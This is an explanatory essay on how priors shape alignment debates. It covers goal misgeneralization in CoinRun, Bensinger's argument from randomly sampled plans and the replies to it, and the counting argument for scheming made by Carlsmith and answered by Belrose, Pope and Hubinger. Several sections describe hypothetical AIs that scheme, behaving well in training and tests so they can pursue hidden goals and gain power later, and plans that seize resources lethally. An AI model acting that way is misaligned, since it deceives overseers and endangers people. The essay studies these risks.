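# Choosing a prior in disputes over what goals AI training produces

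## Why training data leave an AI's goals open

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Researchers in the field often disagree about which goals a trained system will end up with. Developers train a modern AI system by giving a neural network many examples or tasks, scoring what it does, and adjusting it until the scores are good. Any goals it has afterwards are a by-product of these adjustments and were not written into its code.

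An AI could have many different goals and still score well in training. Predicting what it will do in new situations therefore requires a prior, which is a view held beforehand about which goals are likely. People with different priors can look at the same training run and expect very different AIs.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A small video game illustrates the problem clearly. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to test how well learning agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and monsters that kill on contact in between. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program generates as many levels as needed.

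Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to study an agent's goals. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with reward for success) on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent still dodged and jumped as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking the coin up only when it happened to bump into it.

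The 2022 version of the paper calls this goal misgeneralization: outside its training conditions an agent stays competent, but competently pursues something other than what training rewarded. Note that the reward itself was fine. Every point the agent ever earned was for a coin. ("Goal" has a modest meaning here. Koch and colleagues credit a system with a goal when describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behavior, whether or not anything inside the network spells the goal out.)

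In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment at the company Aligned AI and measured the failure. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, while a script that only chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The coin is often on the way, and the remaining 3.6 points are plausibly just the trained agent's skill at not dying or getting stuck. In one of their test levels, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

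Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, and the agents ran past the coin less often as the percentage rose. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) say that 2% was enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun. But in two of the three maze games they built themselves, ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of levels separated the intended goal from its stand-in. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a reliable guide to other systems.

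The training data can't explain why the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin, since both would have scored equally well. The explanation must lie in the learning method. Neural networks learn by some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a batch of examples, works out which small change to each of the network's internal numbers would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats. Many settings of the numbers would fit the examples equally well, but SGD reaches some of them far more readily than others. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution rather than others that fit equally well. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to go right because the action is simple (keep pressing one direction), whereas a coin is a visual pattern that the network has to learn to pick out.

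That guess is reasonable, but inductive bias is hard to reduce to a simple rule. In another of their tests, an agent that had learned to fetch a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch colored shapes in mazes and found that the agents tended to favor shape over color. Both studies used the same family of image-processing networks and the same learning algorithm.

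### What Bayes' rule does with the case

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. For two competing hypotheses its handiest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable the first hypothesis was than the second before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. Multiplying the two gives the odds one should hold afterwards. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* reports that Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the rule from this intuition.

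Now let the hypotheses be that the finished agent's goal is "go right" and that it is "get the coin". The evidence is that the agent reached the coin in level after level of the original game. An agent with either goal would have done that, so the likelihood ratio is 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, evidence that fits two possibilities equally should leave the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. After 200 million time steps, two people who began at even odds and at eight to one for "go right" should therefore still hold those odds.

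Moving the coin changes the likelihood ratio. By Armstrong's count, an agent that only goes right gets a randomly placed coin about 59% of the time. Suppose an agent that seeks coins gets it 95% of the time (an invented figure, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact value). Each coin collected then favors "get the coin" by a factor of 0.95/0.59, or about 1.6. Ten in a row favor it by a factor of more than 100, which outweighs a prior of eight to one for "go right". Moving the coin in some training levels also helps separate the two goals, because an agent that only goes right loses reward on those levels, which gives SGD an error to correct.

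A prior is still needed, though, because no amount of training data can exclude every alternative goal. A third goal, "get the coin in levels like the training levels, and otherwise go right", fits the randomized levels exactly as well as "get the coin" does, and one can invent such goals without end. As far as anyone could see, the agents did not learn them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and it went on to seek coins anywhere in the level, even though "get the coin if it lies in the rightmost 20%" would have earned the same reward in training.

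The same inductive bias made the original experiment fail and the repair work. Anyone who argues only from the number of goals that fit the data has to explain why the repair worked, while anyone who argues that training gives developers what they train for has to explain why the original experiment failed.

### The list matters as well as the weights

So far the list of possibilities (the hypothesis space) has had two entries, and equal weights gave "get the coin" a probability of 1/2. But "go right" could mean "keep moving right", "reach the wall at the end", or "reach the spot where the coin usually lies". If these three goals replace "go right" and all four goals get equal weight, the probability of "get the coin" drops to 1/4. All four fit the original levels perfectly, so the likelihood ratios are still 1 and the probability stays at 1/4. The probability changed only because someone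 described the same agent in more detail.

A test by Koch and colleagues found a distinction inside a network that supports treating the three variants as different goals, rather than one goal under three names. One part of the network chose actions and another estimated future reward. The estimate was highest when the agent stood at the end wall. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it got that far. The part that chose actions was therefore following "keep moving right", while the reward estimates fit "reach the wall".

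The same kind of splitting can also favor coin-seeking. If "go right" stays a single goal and "get the coin" is split into "touch the yellow thing", "touch the round thing" and "touch whatever ends the level without killing me", equal weights give coin-seeking a probability of 3/4.

The principle of indifference gives equal weight to possibilities when one has no reason to favor any of them. A standard complaint, which *How to be indifferent* tries to answer, is that the weights depend on how one divides up the possibilities. People's judgments show the same dependence even when they aren't applying the principle. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) point out that asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week suggests two cases, and so a starting point of 1/2. Asking how likely the hottest day is to be Sunday suggests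 seven cases, and a starting point of 1/7. They found that judgments lean toward whichever starting point the wording suggests. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but finds it more dependent on context than expected. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports the bias even among top experts in decision analysis, although knowing more about the subject being judged reduces it.

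A common alternative to weighting goals equally is to give a goal whose shortest description takes L bits a weight of 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight. If "go right" takes 10 bits and "get the coin" takes 13, their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, and "get the coin" has a probability of 1/9. Ray Solomonoff's prior extends the idea to every possible computer program.

Splitting "go right" into three variants changes the probability of "get the coin" much less here than under equal weights, where it halved it, because a more detailed goal takes more bits to describe. If each variant takes 12 bits, each has a quarter of the weight that "go right" had, and together they have three quarters of it. The odds against "get the coin" fall from 8:1 to 6:1, so its probability rises from 1/9 to 1/7.

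A prior based on description length requires someone to choose the language. In a language with a short word for "coin" and none for "right", the two lengths could swap, which would reverse the eight-to-one odds. A description that is short in English may not be short in whatever terms SGD effectively works in.

### Three questions that run together

When two people disagree about the goals of a future AI, "your prior is wrong" can mean at least three things. The objection may be to which goals the prior includes and how finely it splits them, to the weights it gives them, or to which facts about training it already takes into account. The last is the easiest to overlook, and it matters a great deal for language models.

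Developers first pre-train these models to predict a large body of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, they use example answers, human ratings and tasks whose results a program can check to turn the model into an assistant or agent. Someone can set a prior over the finished model's goals before considering any of this training or after considering part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* describes background information as already codified in the probabilities one begins with, so it matters what information someone has included.

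In a made-up example, Ana sets her prior before considering any training and puts the odds of broadly human-like goals at 1 to 1,000. She then counts pre-training on human text as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and arrives at odds of 10 to 1 in favor. Ben starts from the pre-trained model and calls 10 to 1 his prior. Their priors differ by a factor of 10,000, but they reach the same odds. Ben would count the human text twice if he also cited it as further evidence, and Ana would leave it out entirely if she forgot to update on it.

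There is some evidence that the calculation should include earlier stages of training. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on another. The agents still valued what they had come to value in the first stage, even where the second stage gave no reward for it, and reversing the order of the stages could change their final preferences considerably. A prior for the second stage that ignored the first would have predicted these preferences badly. However, these were small networks in toy mazes, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

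Most people in this dispute start from one of two pictures. In the first, the likely goals are human-like motives. On this view, a model that has learned to predict human text has learned to represent the characters who produce it (their simulated versions are often called personas), and post-training mostly selects and adjusts one of them. The list of possible goals is fairly short, the prior gives more weight to motives that are common in human writing, and it already takes pre-training into account.

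In the other view, the possible goals are everything a capable system could steer toward, or every plan it could carry out, and human motives are a tiny part of that space. Training removes the goals that do badly in training, but leaves an enormous number that do well there and lead to different behavior elsewhere. People who hold this view disagree about whether to weight the remaining goals equally or by simplicity, but either way they expect the intended goal to get a small share of the probability. They tend to think a model can learn about human text without that text shaping what it pursues.

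The CoinRun experiment cannot show which side is right. The two sides disagree most about the role of human text in training, and the CoinRun agent was not trained on any.

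## The argument from randomly sampled plans

Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives an unusually explicit version of the second of these pictures, about plans rather than goals. It lists ten reasons for expecting advanced AI to end in catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of that outcome, carried the piece on its site, and commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about it at length.

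The argument about plans takes up two of the ten reasons. Bensinger did not number its steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Consider every plan that someone could write down in an existing formal language, such as a programming language. A plan is any sequence of actions, and producing text counts as an action.
2. Draw one of these plans at random, with short plans more likely than long ones.
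3. Suppose you know only one thing about the plan, which is that carrying it out would achieve some superhuman technological feat. Bensinger's example is inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a detailed simulation of a person's brain on a computer).
4. A plan that manages something so hard will usually build up a lot of knowledge and power along the way. It is also more likely to work if it gathers resources and removes threats.
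5. Human bodies are resources, and so are the food, water and air that people need. People are also threats, because they could build a rival AI.
6. Carrying out the plan would therefore kill everyone, with very high probability.
7. Machine learning is heading toward systems that, in the respects that count, resemble plans drawn in this way more than they resemble plans made by a civilization of human geniuses.

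Steps 1 to 6 describe sampling plans at random, which nobody intends to do, and step 7 connects this to AI. In a footnote, Bensinger grants that neither half of the comparison in step 7 describes machine learning well. He argues that people feel safe around plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human brains, and he expects future AI's plans to be neither weak nor human.

Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, wrote that people who expect ruin reach that view by a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence, not by deduction. It would therefore be unfair to hold the argument from randomly sampled plans to the standard of a proof, but one can still ask how large an update it justifies.

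### Why the danger is supposed to lie in the plans

Steps 4 and 5 rest on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's (2012) version, agents that are intelligent enough will pursue similar intermediate goals across a wide range of final goals. An observer can also reason backward from the means to the agent. In an example from *Instrumental convergence*, someone who finds a huge machine strung with superconducting cables can tell that advanced aliens built it without knowing what it is for, because many different purposes would lead to such a machine.

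Bensinger applies the thesis to the plans themselves. Gathering resources helps a plan succeed no matter who wrote it or why, so he locates the danger in "the task itself" and calls it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about agents or self-awareness. He argues in the comments that this emphasis matters in practice, because people who locate the danger in the program are tempted to treat it like a caged lion and assume they are safe if the AI can give advice but not act. That restriction wouldn't protect them if the advice were a lethal plan and people carried it out.

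Richard Ngo, another AI researcher on the worried side, called this a terrible framing because agents that try to achieve goals are exactly what he worries about. Alex Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, objected that the argument isn't about instrumental convergence. Bostrom's thesis is about most goals, whereas Bensinger's claim is about most successful plans, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence". Evidence for one need not support the other, so someone could agree that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power and still doubt that most short plans for whole-brain emulation are lethal.

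### Two plans in two languages

Bensinger doesn't say exactly how a plan's length determines its weight, so this example uses the usual 2^-L for a plan of L bits. Suppose only two plans would succeed, a lethal one that takes 20 bits to write down and a safe one that takes 26. (Real plans would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the odds.) The odds are 2^-20 to 2^-26, or 64 to 1, in favor of the lethal plan, which gives it a probability of 98.5%.

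The same two plans can be written in a second language that has short words for asking permission and long ones for seizing a power grid. In this language, the lethal plan takes 24 bits and the safe one takes 20. The odds are now 16 to 1 in favor of the safe plan, and the probability of the lethal one falls to about 6%, even though the plans and their consequences haven't changed.

Bensinger says the plans can be written "in any extant formal language", which looks like an attempt to deal with this problem. This excludes a language invented to get a particular answer, such as one in which a single symbol stands for the safe plan. But existing languages also differ in which plans they describe briefly, and he gives no reason to think that they all favor lethal ones. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can change description lengths, but the limit can be far larger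 than the few bits at stake here, so someone would still have to show that no existing language reverses the result.

A better defense is that the argument concerns whole classes of plans, not one plan of each kind. Suppose a lethal plan is 40 bits long, but only 18 of the bits have to be right and the other 22 can be anything. There are then 2^22 working versions (about four million), each weighing 2^-40, so together they weigh 2^-18. A safe plan of 20 bits that all have to be right weighs 2^-20. The lethal class has four times the weight, even though each plan in it is twice as long. If lethal plans have a large advantage of this kind, a new language would have to shorten safe plans in general to reverse it.

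Lethal plans may not have this advantage. One commenter on Bensinger's post could not see why they should dominate merely because we select plans that succeed. The commenter guessed that the reasoning was the one given above, that a plan that seizes everything is robust, so more of its variations work. But a fully worked-out plan for taking over the world might be much more complicated than a modest one. If it has ten more bits that must be right, the chance of sampling such a plan falls by a factor of 1,024.

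Selecting for success also shifts the odds less than it may seem. In the example, both plans were certain to work. If instead the lethal plan works 90% of the time and the safe one 45%, learning that the plan succeeded doubles the odds in favor of the lethal plan, which is one bit of evidence. The lethal plan's 64 to 1 lead in the first language becomes 128 to 1, but the safe plan still leads by 8 to 1 in the second. Success outweighs the choice of language only if safe plans hardly ever work. That could be true of whole-brain emulation, but it is a claim about engineering, and Bensinger supports it with only a few sentences.

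Another commenter accepted the conclusion, but for a reason that they thought made the argument mostly circular. A plan that spells out all the neuroscience and engineering would be enormous, they said, while a much shorter one is "run this sketchy program on your computers, then do what it says", where the program turns into an extremely capable AI. Bensinger replied that the argument isn't circular, and that the AI is just an extra step in how a random plan destroys the world.

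The objection seems stronger than that reply implies. If typical short plans work by building an AI, then whether they kill everyone depends on what that AI does, which is the question the argument was meant to settle.

### Does training sample anything like this?

Step 7 got the most criticism. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied to Bensinger that SGD is nothing like sampling at random from all the network settings that score well in training. He cited a paper in which good solutions cluster together in the space of possible settings, which biases training in a way that depends on the geometry of that space. He doubted that short plans in a formal language have the same geometry. He also drew the opposite conclusion from one of Bensinger's points, arguing that human brains are products of search processes and human plans don't look random, which is some evidence against expecting search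 to produce random plans.

Several people thought Pope had misread the word "random". One answered that even if the paper is right (it studied a toy model with unusual binary networks), SGD still samples at random, only with a different bias. Another pointed to experiments in which SGD had much the same inductive bias as repeatedly setting all of a network's parameters at random until the network happens to score well. This far cruder method already favors simple solutions, because many more settings produce simple behavior than any particular complicated behavior.

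Work outside the thread also supports a bias toward simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real-world data tends to have low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces the data) and that neural networks are biased toward such data. They show that networks designed for images can compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. So Bensinger's argument is weaker elsewhere than in its use of the word "random".

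Pope's second reply is harder to answer. Any training process can be described as random sampling with some bias, and so can human learning, so fitting that description can't be what makes AI dangerous. Pope wrote that Bensinger's conclusion requires a stronger claim about which prior an AI has and how it differs from a human learner's.

A commenter, dxu, asked why it isn't enough for the argument that a network's biases differ from ours, since an arbitrary bias unlike ours is unlikely to pick the plans we would pick. Pope answered that people's biases also differ, without making them hopelessly misaligned with one another. He added that even split-brain patients, whose brains have a markedly different architecture, do not end up with alien values, and that training on human data gives a network at least somewhat human biases.

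Another commenter, who sided with dxu and put the burden of proof on anyone who expects things to go well, suggested that Bensinger restate the argument. In the suggested version, human biology and culture give human plans many special properties. Large neural networks lack those features, so their plans will differ from ours far more than any two people's plans differ, and instrumental convergence makes the difference deadly. This version is clearly better because it drops the formal language and makes a claim about actual AI systems, which evidence could support or undermine.

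### How alien is a language model?

Bensinger had anticipated the appeal to human data. He wrote that a system can model people without being like a person, just as it can model clouds without being like a cloud. In his view, most ways of imitating humans successfully look like a complex and alien optimization process that happens to be good at imitation. This is another claim about what most members of a space are like, in this case the space of programs that imitate people, and it needs weights on those programs just as much as the earlier claim needed weights on plans.

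Jacob Cannell took nearly the opposite view in the comments. He argued that language models and human brains learn from much the same data with similar objectives, and arrive at the same internal representations and even the same cognitive biases. He called the models "extremely human, not alien at all". When someone asked whether an alien species able to build an industrial civilization would be more alien than a language model, he said it obviously would.

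The questioner had specified that the aliens grew up on Earth, in an orphanage where they had to watch television and read the internet, which Cannell first overlooked. Cannell thought such aliens would be "mostly earthlings in alien bodies". He would not say whether they or language models would be more alien, because he considers neither very alien. The questioner held that a language model is less like us than even these aliens, since whatever makes language models human-like in Cannell's view should apply to the aliens at least as strongly.

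One reply to Cannell was that his argument proves too much, because it would also apply to an ideal predictor that starts from Solomonoff's prior over all programs. That predictor would learn from the same data, with the same objective of predicting what comes next, yet nobody would infer that it thinks like a person. Cannell answered that with unlimited computing power the predictor would recreate actual human brains inside its predictions. The critic was not persuaded, because a system can contain simulated humans without using them to make its plans.

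Cannell conceded that two agents could share a perfect model of the world and still try to kill each other because they have different reward functions. He doesn't claim that language models are safe by default, and he pointed out that humans aren't aligned with each other by default either. He hopes that recorded human thought contains plans and value judgments as well as facts, so that a model trained on it can pick up some of the values, and developers can influence which ones by choosing the data.

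*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* isolates the disagreement with a thought experiment in which aliens train a language model on their own internet. If the text determines how a model thinks, as Cannell believes, the aliens' model should think more like the aliens than like our language models. If the training method determines it, the aliens' model and ours should resemble each other more than either resembles the beings who wrote its text.

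Another commenter suggested avoiding the problem by asking a model how a human would do the task, then following the answer. The plans humans would come up with are a very different set from all the plans that would work, so Bensinger would need a separate argument that they are dangerous. But accurate predictions of what people would do are limited to what people can do, and his argument is about tasks beyond human ability.

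### A prior over plans and a prior over planners

In the same thread, a commenter drew a distinction that clears up much of this. A prior that favors short plans is very different from a prior that favors simple models of the world, which then generate plans. Bensinger's lottery uses the former. Training produces something closer to the latter, because SGD adjusts a network, and the network writes the plans. A simple network can write a very long plan, and how likely a plan is depends on which networks training tends to produce:

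P(lethal plan) = the sum, over all planners, of P(planner) × P(lethal plan, given that planner)

Suppose training can produce only two kinds of planner, both able to invent whole-brain emulation. A human-like planner writes a lethal plan 1% of the time, and an alien one does so 99% of the time. The chance of a lethal plan is then about 11% if training produces the alien kind with probability 10%, and about 89% if that probability is 90%. Bensinger's steps 1 to 6 could at most justify the 99% figure, and only if the alien planner chooses plans much as his lottery does. They have no bearing on whether the probability that training produces the alien kind is 10% or 90%.

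The argument makes a plausible case that nobody should carry out a plan of unknown origin merely because it would achieve something superhuman. Even this depends on how the total weight of the lethal plans compares with that of the safe ones, which nobody has worked out. The argument establishes very little about planners without step 7, which rests on the disputed claims about human data and human brains.

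Turner reaches a similar verdict by a different route. He represents an AI as a function that takes the set of possible plans and picks one. People who see the danger in the task itself, he argues, are implicitly assuming a function that always picks the plan with the highest chance of success:

f(Plans) = the plan p in Plans with the highest SuccessProbability(p)

Suppose that the best plan of all works 90% of the time and the best safe plan works 80% of the time. The gap of ten points is what Turner calls the alignment tax. Its size is a fact about the world, and Bensinger may be right that it is large for the hardest tasks. Whether an AI would accept the lower chance of success in order to stay safe is a fact about that AI. (The formula doesn't quite fit Bensinger, who draws plans at random and does not pick the best one, but Turner makes the same complaint about the random draw: it too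 is an assumption about how AIs choose.)

A commenter on Turner's post gave the best defense of Bensinger, using an analogy to two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. In almost every arrangement of the molecules, neither side holds more than 55% of them, so anyone who shuts the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than that on one side. A device that tracked the molecules and worked the door fast enough could in principle succeed, but counting arrangements is still a good first explanation of why people fail. In the same way, the commenter suggested, "most programs that lead to whole-brain emulation kill everyone" might be a good first explanation of why a real attempt goes wrong, even though the claim is false under some distributions over programs. The commenter left open whether the analogy holds for AI.

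Counting works for gas because collisions keep scrambling the molecules, so no arrangement is favored. It may not work for training, which is more like the device at the door. Nearly all settings of a large network's parameters produce gibberish, yet SGD reliably finds the rare ones that don't. Bensinger's defenders can reply that SGD finds rare settings only when they score better in training, and that safe and unsafe success at hard tasks may score the same.

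Turner allows for a weaker conjecture, that optimizing hard for success may by default produce AIs that select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many dangerous plans. This conjecture is about planners, and researchers could test it on AIs trained this way.

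## The counting argument for scheming

Another argument, about scheming, counts the AIs that training could produce. An AI is scheming if it behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A schemer would also behave well in its developers' tests, so they could easily mistake it for the AI they wanted.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the probability that training produces a schemer at about 25%. The estimate is for an AI that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was pre-trained and then trained with human feedback on long and varied real-world tasks. Carlsmith says a substantial part of his 25% comes from something like a count of goals.

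### Why there seem to be more schemers

Suppose developers reward an AI for the gold coins it collects in each episode (roughly, the stretch of time over which training scores its behavior). Carlsmith sorts the AIs that would score well into four kinds:

- AIs that want gold coins.
- AIs that want something so closely tied to gold coins that training never separates the two, as "go right" was in CoinRun.
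- AIs that want the reward itself.
- Schemers, which want something beyond the episode, such as as many paperclips as possible over all of time, and collect coins because scoring well now helps them get power later.

The argument then runs:

1. An AI of any of the first three kinds needs a fairly specific goal to score well.
2. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good strategy for reaching it. Staples or happiness would do as well as paperclips.
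3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, SGD will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he doesn't accept the move to step 4. That move would work if SGD were equally likely to produce each AI that scores well, but SGD might favor or disfavor a whole kind of AI. He compares the problem to guessing where a man named Bob ate. In the numbers he used later, Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant gets equal weight, the probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91%. If Bob chooses a cuisine first and nobody knows his taste, the probability is 1/3.

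Counting also tends to ignore how strongly training selects among goals. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories still build cars. In Carlsmith's toy example, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't. If one step of SGD can halve the remaining set of goals, 100 steps would cancel that advantage, and he understands that a large training run may have more than a million. This only works if those steps select against schemers, and the argument so far has assumed that schemers score as well as any other model. Carlsmith thinks they may score slightly worse, because a schemer has to put effort into working out when to behave and when to misbehave.

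He is persuaded instead by a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training won't select a schemer. The number of ways is a reason to take scheming seriously, but it doesn't determine the probability. He wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility of an AI that games its training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since that requires one odd goal. He admits that the argument is unprincipled, and he worries that it persuades him partly because the people around him already take scheming seriously.

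One can make the hazy argument a little less hazy. Let w be the probability that SGD treats individual AIs alike, and suppose that otherwise it treats the four kinds alike. With 2^100 schemers to every non-schemer,

P(schemer) ≈ w + (1 − w)/4

If w is 10%, this comes to about 33%, and if w is 50%, to about 63%. A ratio of 2^20 would give almost exactly the same answers, so once schemers are very numerous it hardly matters how numerous they are. The number of kinds does matter. Lump the three honest kinds together and the 1/4 becomes 1/2. (With w at zero the formula gives 25%, but Carlsmith did not get his figure this way.)

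### A proof that networks can't learn to add

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalizes has to compute something fairly specific, but one that overfits can do almost anything on examples it hasn't seen. By the parody's reasoning, there are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so SGD should produce one.

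They quantify this with an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A complete table of answers, right or wrong, assigns one of these sums to each pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible tables, a number with about 430 million digits. The training set had 992 problems. Fixing those answers still leaves 19,999^99,999,008 tables that score perfectly in training, and this number also has about 430 million digits.

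The share of these tables that get even half of the other problems right was too small for the software that Belrose and Pope tried. A rough calculation puts it near 1 in 10^185,000,000. The count therefore predicts overfitting with as much certainty as anyone could ask for, and the network generalized anyway. The count also predicts that larger networks should do worse, because they can represent more bad tables, but wider networks usually generalize better. (Networks that fit the training data and fail elsewhere do exist, and researchers have produced them on purpose.)

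A commenter on the essay objected that today's networks generalize because people spent years learning how to stop them from overfitting. The earliest networks probably overfitted by default, so the earliest networks capable of scheming might scheme by default. This is a fair warning about first attempts, but it doesn't support the counting argument. If some years of engineering can overcome odds of 10^185,000,000 to 1, those odds were never a useful guide to what training produces.

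### Chords and cubes

Belrose and Pope think the problem with both arguments is that they rely on the principle of indifference. They say the principle looks sensible because it works for coins and dice, but people design coins and dice so that it does. Elsewhere it leads to contradictions, including two famous ones.

The older one comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

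- Choose the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The answer is 1/3.
- Choose a radius at random, choose a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the center. The answer is 1/2.
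- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which covers a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's version is about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less depends on which quantity we treat as equally likely to take any value. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability is 1/2. But a cube with a half-foot side has faces of 1/4 of a square foot, so if all face areas up to one square foot are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Its volume is 1/8 of a cubic foot, so if all volumes up to one cubic foot are equally likely, the probability is 1/8.

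The cube is a bigger problem for the principle than the CoinRun example. In CoinRun, the probability of "get the coin" fell because someone split "go right" into three more detailed goals, and one could reply that everybody should use the most detailed list available. That reply doesn't work for the cube, because its side length, face area and volume each describe it completely, and none is more detailed than the others.

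### Does the AI have a goal to be indifferent about?

Belrose and Pope quote the philosopher Michael Huemer as saying that the most common response to these paradoxes is to declare the principle false. Huemer would instead repair it. He says that if one variable explains another, the probabilities for the second must come from the probabilities for the first, so indifference applies only to the most basic variable in the explanation. This repair works when people know which variable explains the other. If the cube factory sets a saw to a random length, the length determines the volume and the answer is 1/2. If it pours a random amount of metal into an adjustable mold, the volume determines the length and the answer is 1/8.

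Huemer's rule could save the counting argument for scheming from the parody, because the parody counts a network's outputs and the original counts goals. Whether it does depends on what a goal is, which is a question in the philosophy of mind. If a goal is something inside the AI that explains its outputs, the rule permits indifference about goals but not about outputs, so the parody fails and the original argument still stands. If a goal is only a summary of how the AI behaves, the behavior is more basic, so the rule doesn't permit indifference about goals either.

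Belrose and Pope call the first view goal realism. In its cleanest form, an AI has a slot that holds a goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. They hold the second view, goal reductionism, on which a network learns a collection of habits that different situations set off, and people may or may not find it useful to describe the result as pursuing a goal. They give several reasons:

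- A separate slot is expensive. An engine that could serve any goal would have to carry information that is useless for the goal it actually has, and training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.
- An explicit objective inside a system needn't be what the system pursues. They imagine hospital software in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Give the classifier enough plans to choose from and it will pick something silly, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It won't pick blackmailing the administration to cancel all surgery, because nothing in the records it learned from would give such a plan an extreme score.
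- Realism proves too much about animals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't tell frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at small black dots, since both catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that there need not be any precise fact about which the frog is aiming at, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that eat.

The CoinRun agent is slight evidence against the view that a trained agent has a single goal stored in a single slot. Its actions fit the goal "keep moving right", while its reward estimates fit "reach the wall".

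People are the obvious counterexample. In his reply to the essay, Carlsmith says that he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go to New York. His representation of that goal explains what he does. An AI that plans in this way would have goals in a fairly full sense, whether or not it stores them in a distinct place. Another commenter noted that a representation can be real without having a precise content. Some pattern of firing in the frog's brain makes the frog snap, even if nothing determines whether that pattern represents flies or dots.

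Belrose later described this part of the essay as a fallback, aimed only at readers who still accept some form of indifference. Even they may not have needed it. Even if goal realism is true, the AI's starting parameters, its data and the way SGD adjusts it explain which goal it has. By Huemer's own rule, the probabilities for goals should then come from the probabilities for those factors. So although goal realism makes goals more basic than behavior, indifference still shouldn't be applied directly to goals.

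### Counting programs instead

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose earlier work Carlsmith cites as an example of the argument, thinks the parody rests on an elementary mistake. It counts functions, meaning complete tables of answers, and weights each table equally. But SGD adjusts a network's parameters, and many parameter settings produce the same table. Hubinger says his own arguments were always about parameter settings or programs.

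Addition illustrates the difference. Take all programs 20,000 bits long. Suppose a program that adds correctly needs 1,000 of those bits (an invented figure) and the other 19,000 can be anything, such as comments the computer ignores. A program that has memorized the 992 training answers needs about 14,000 bits just to store them, because picking one sum out of 19,999 takes a little over 14 bits. That leaves fewer than 6,000 bits for everything else, including what to do on all the other problems. So there are 2^19,000 versions of the adding program and fewer than 2^6,000 versions of the memorizing one. This count predicts that the network will learn to add.

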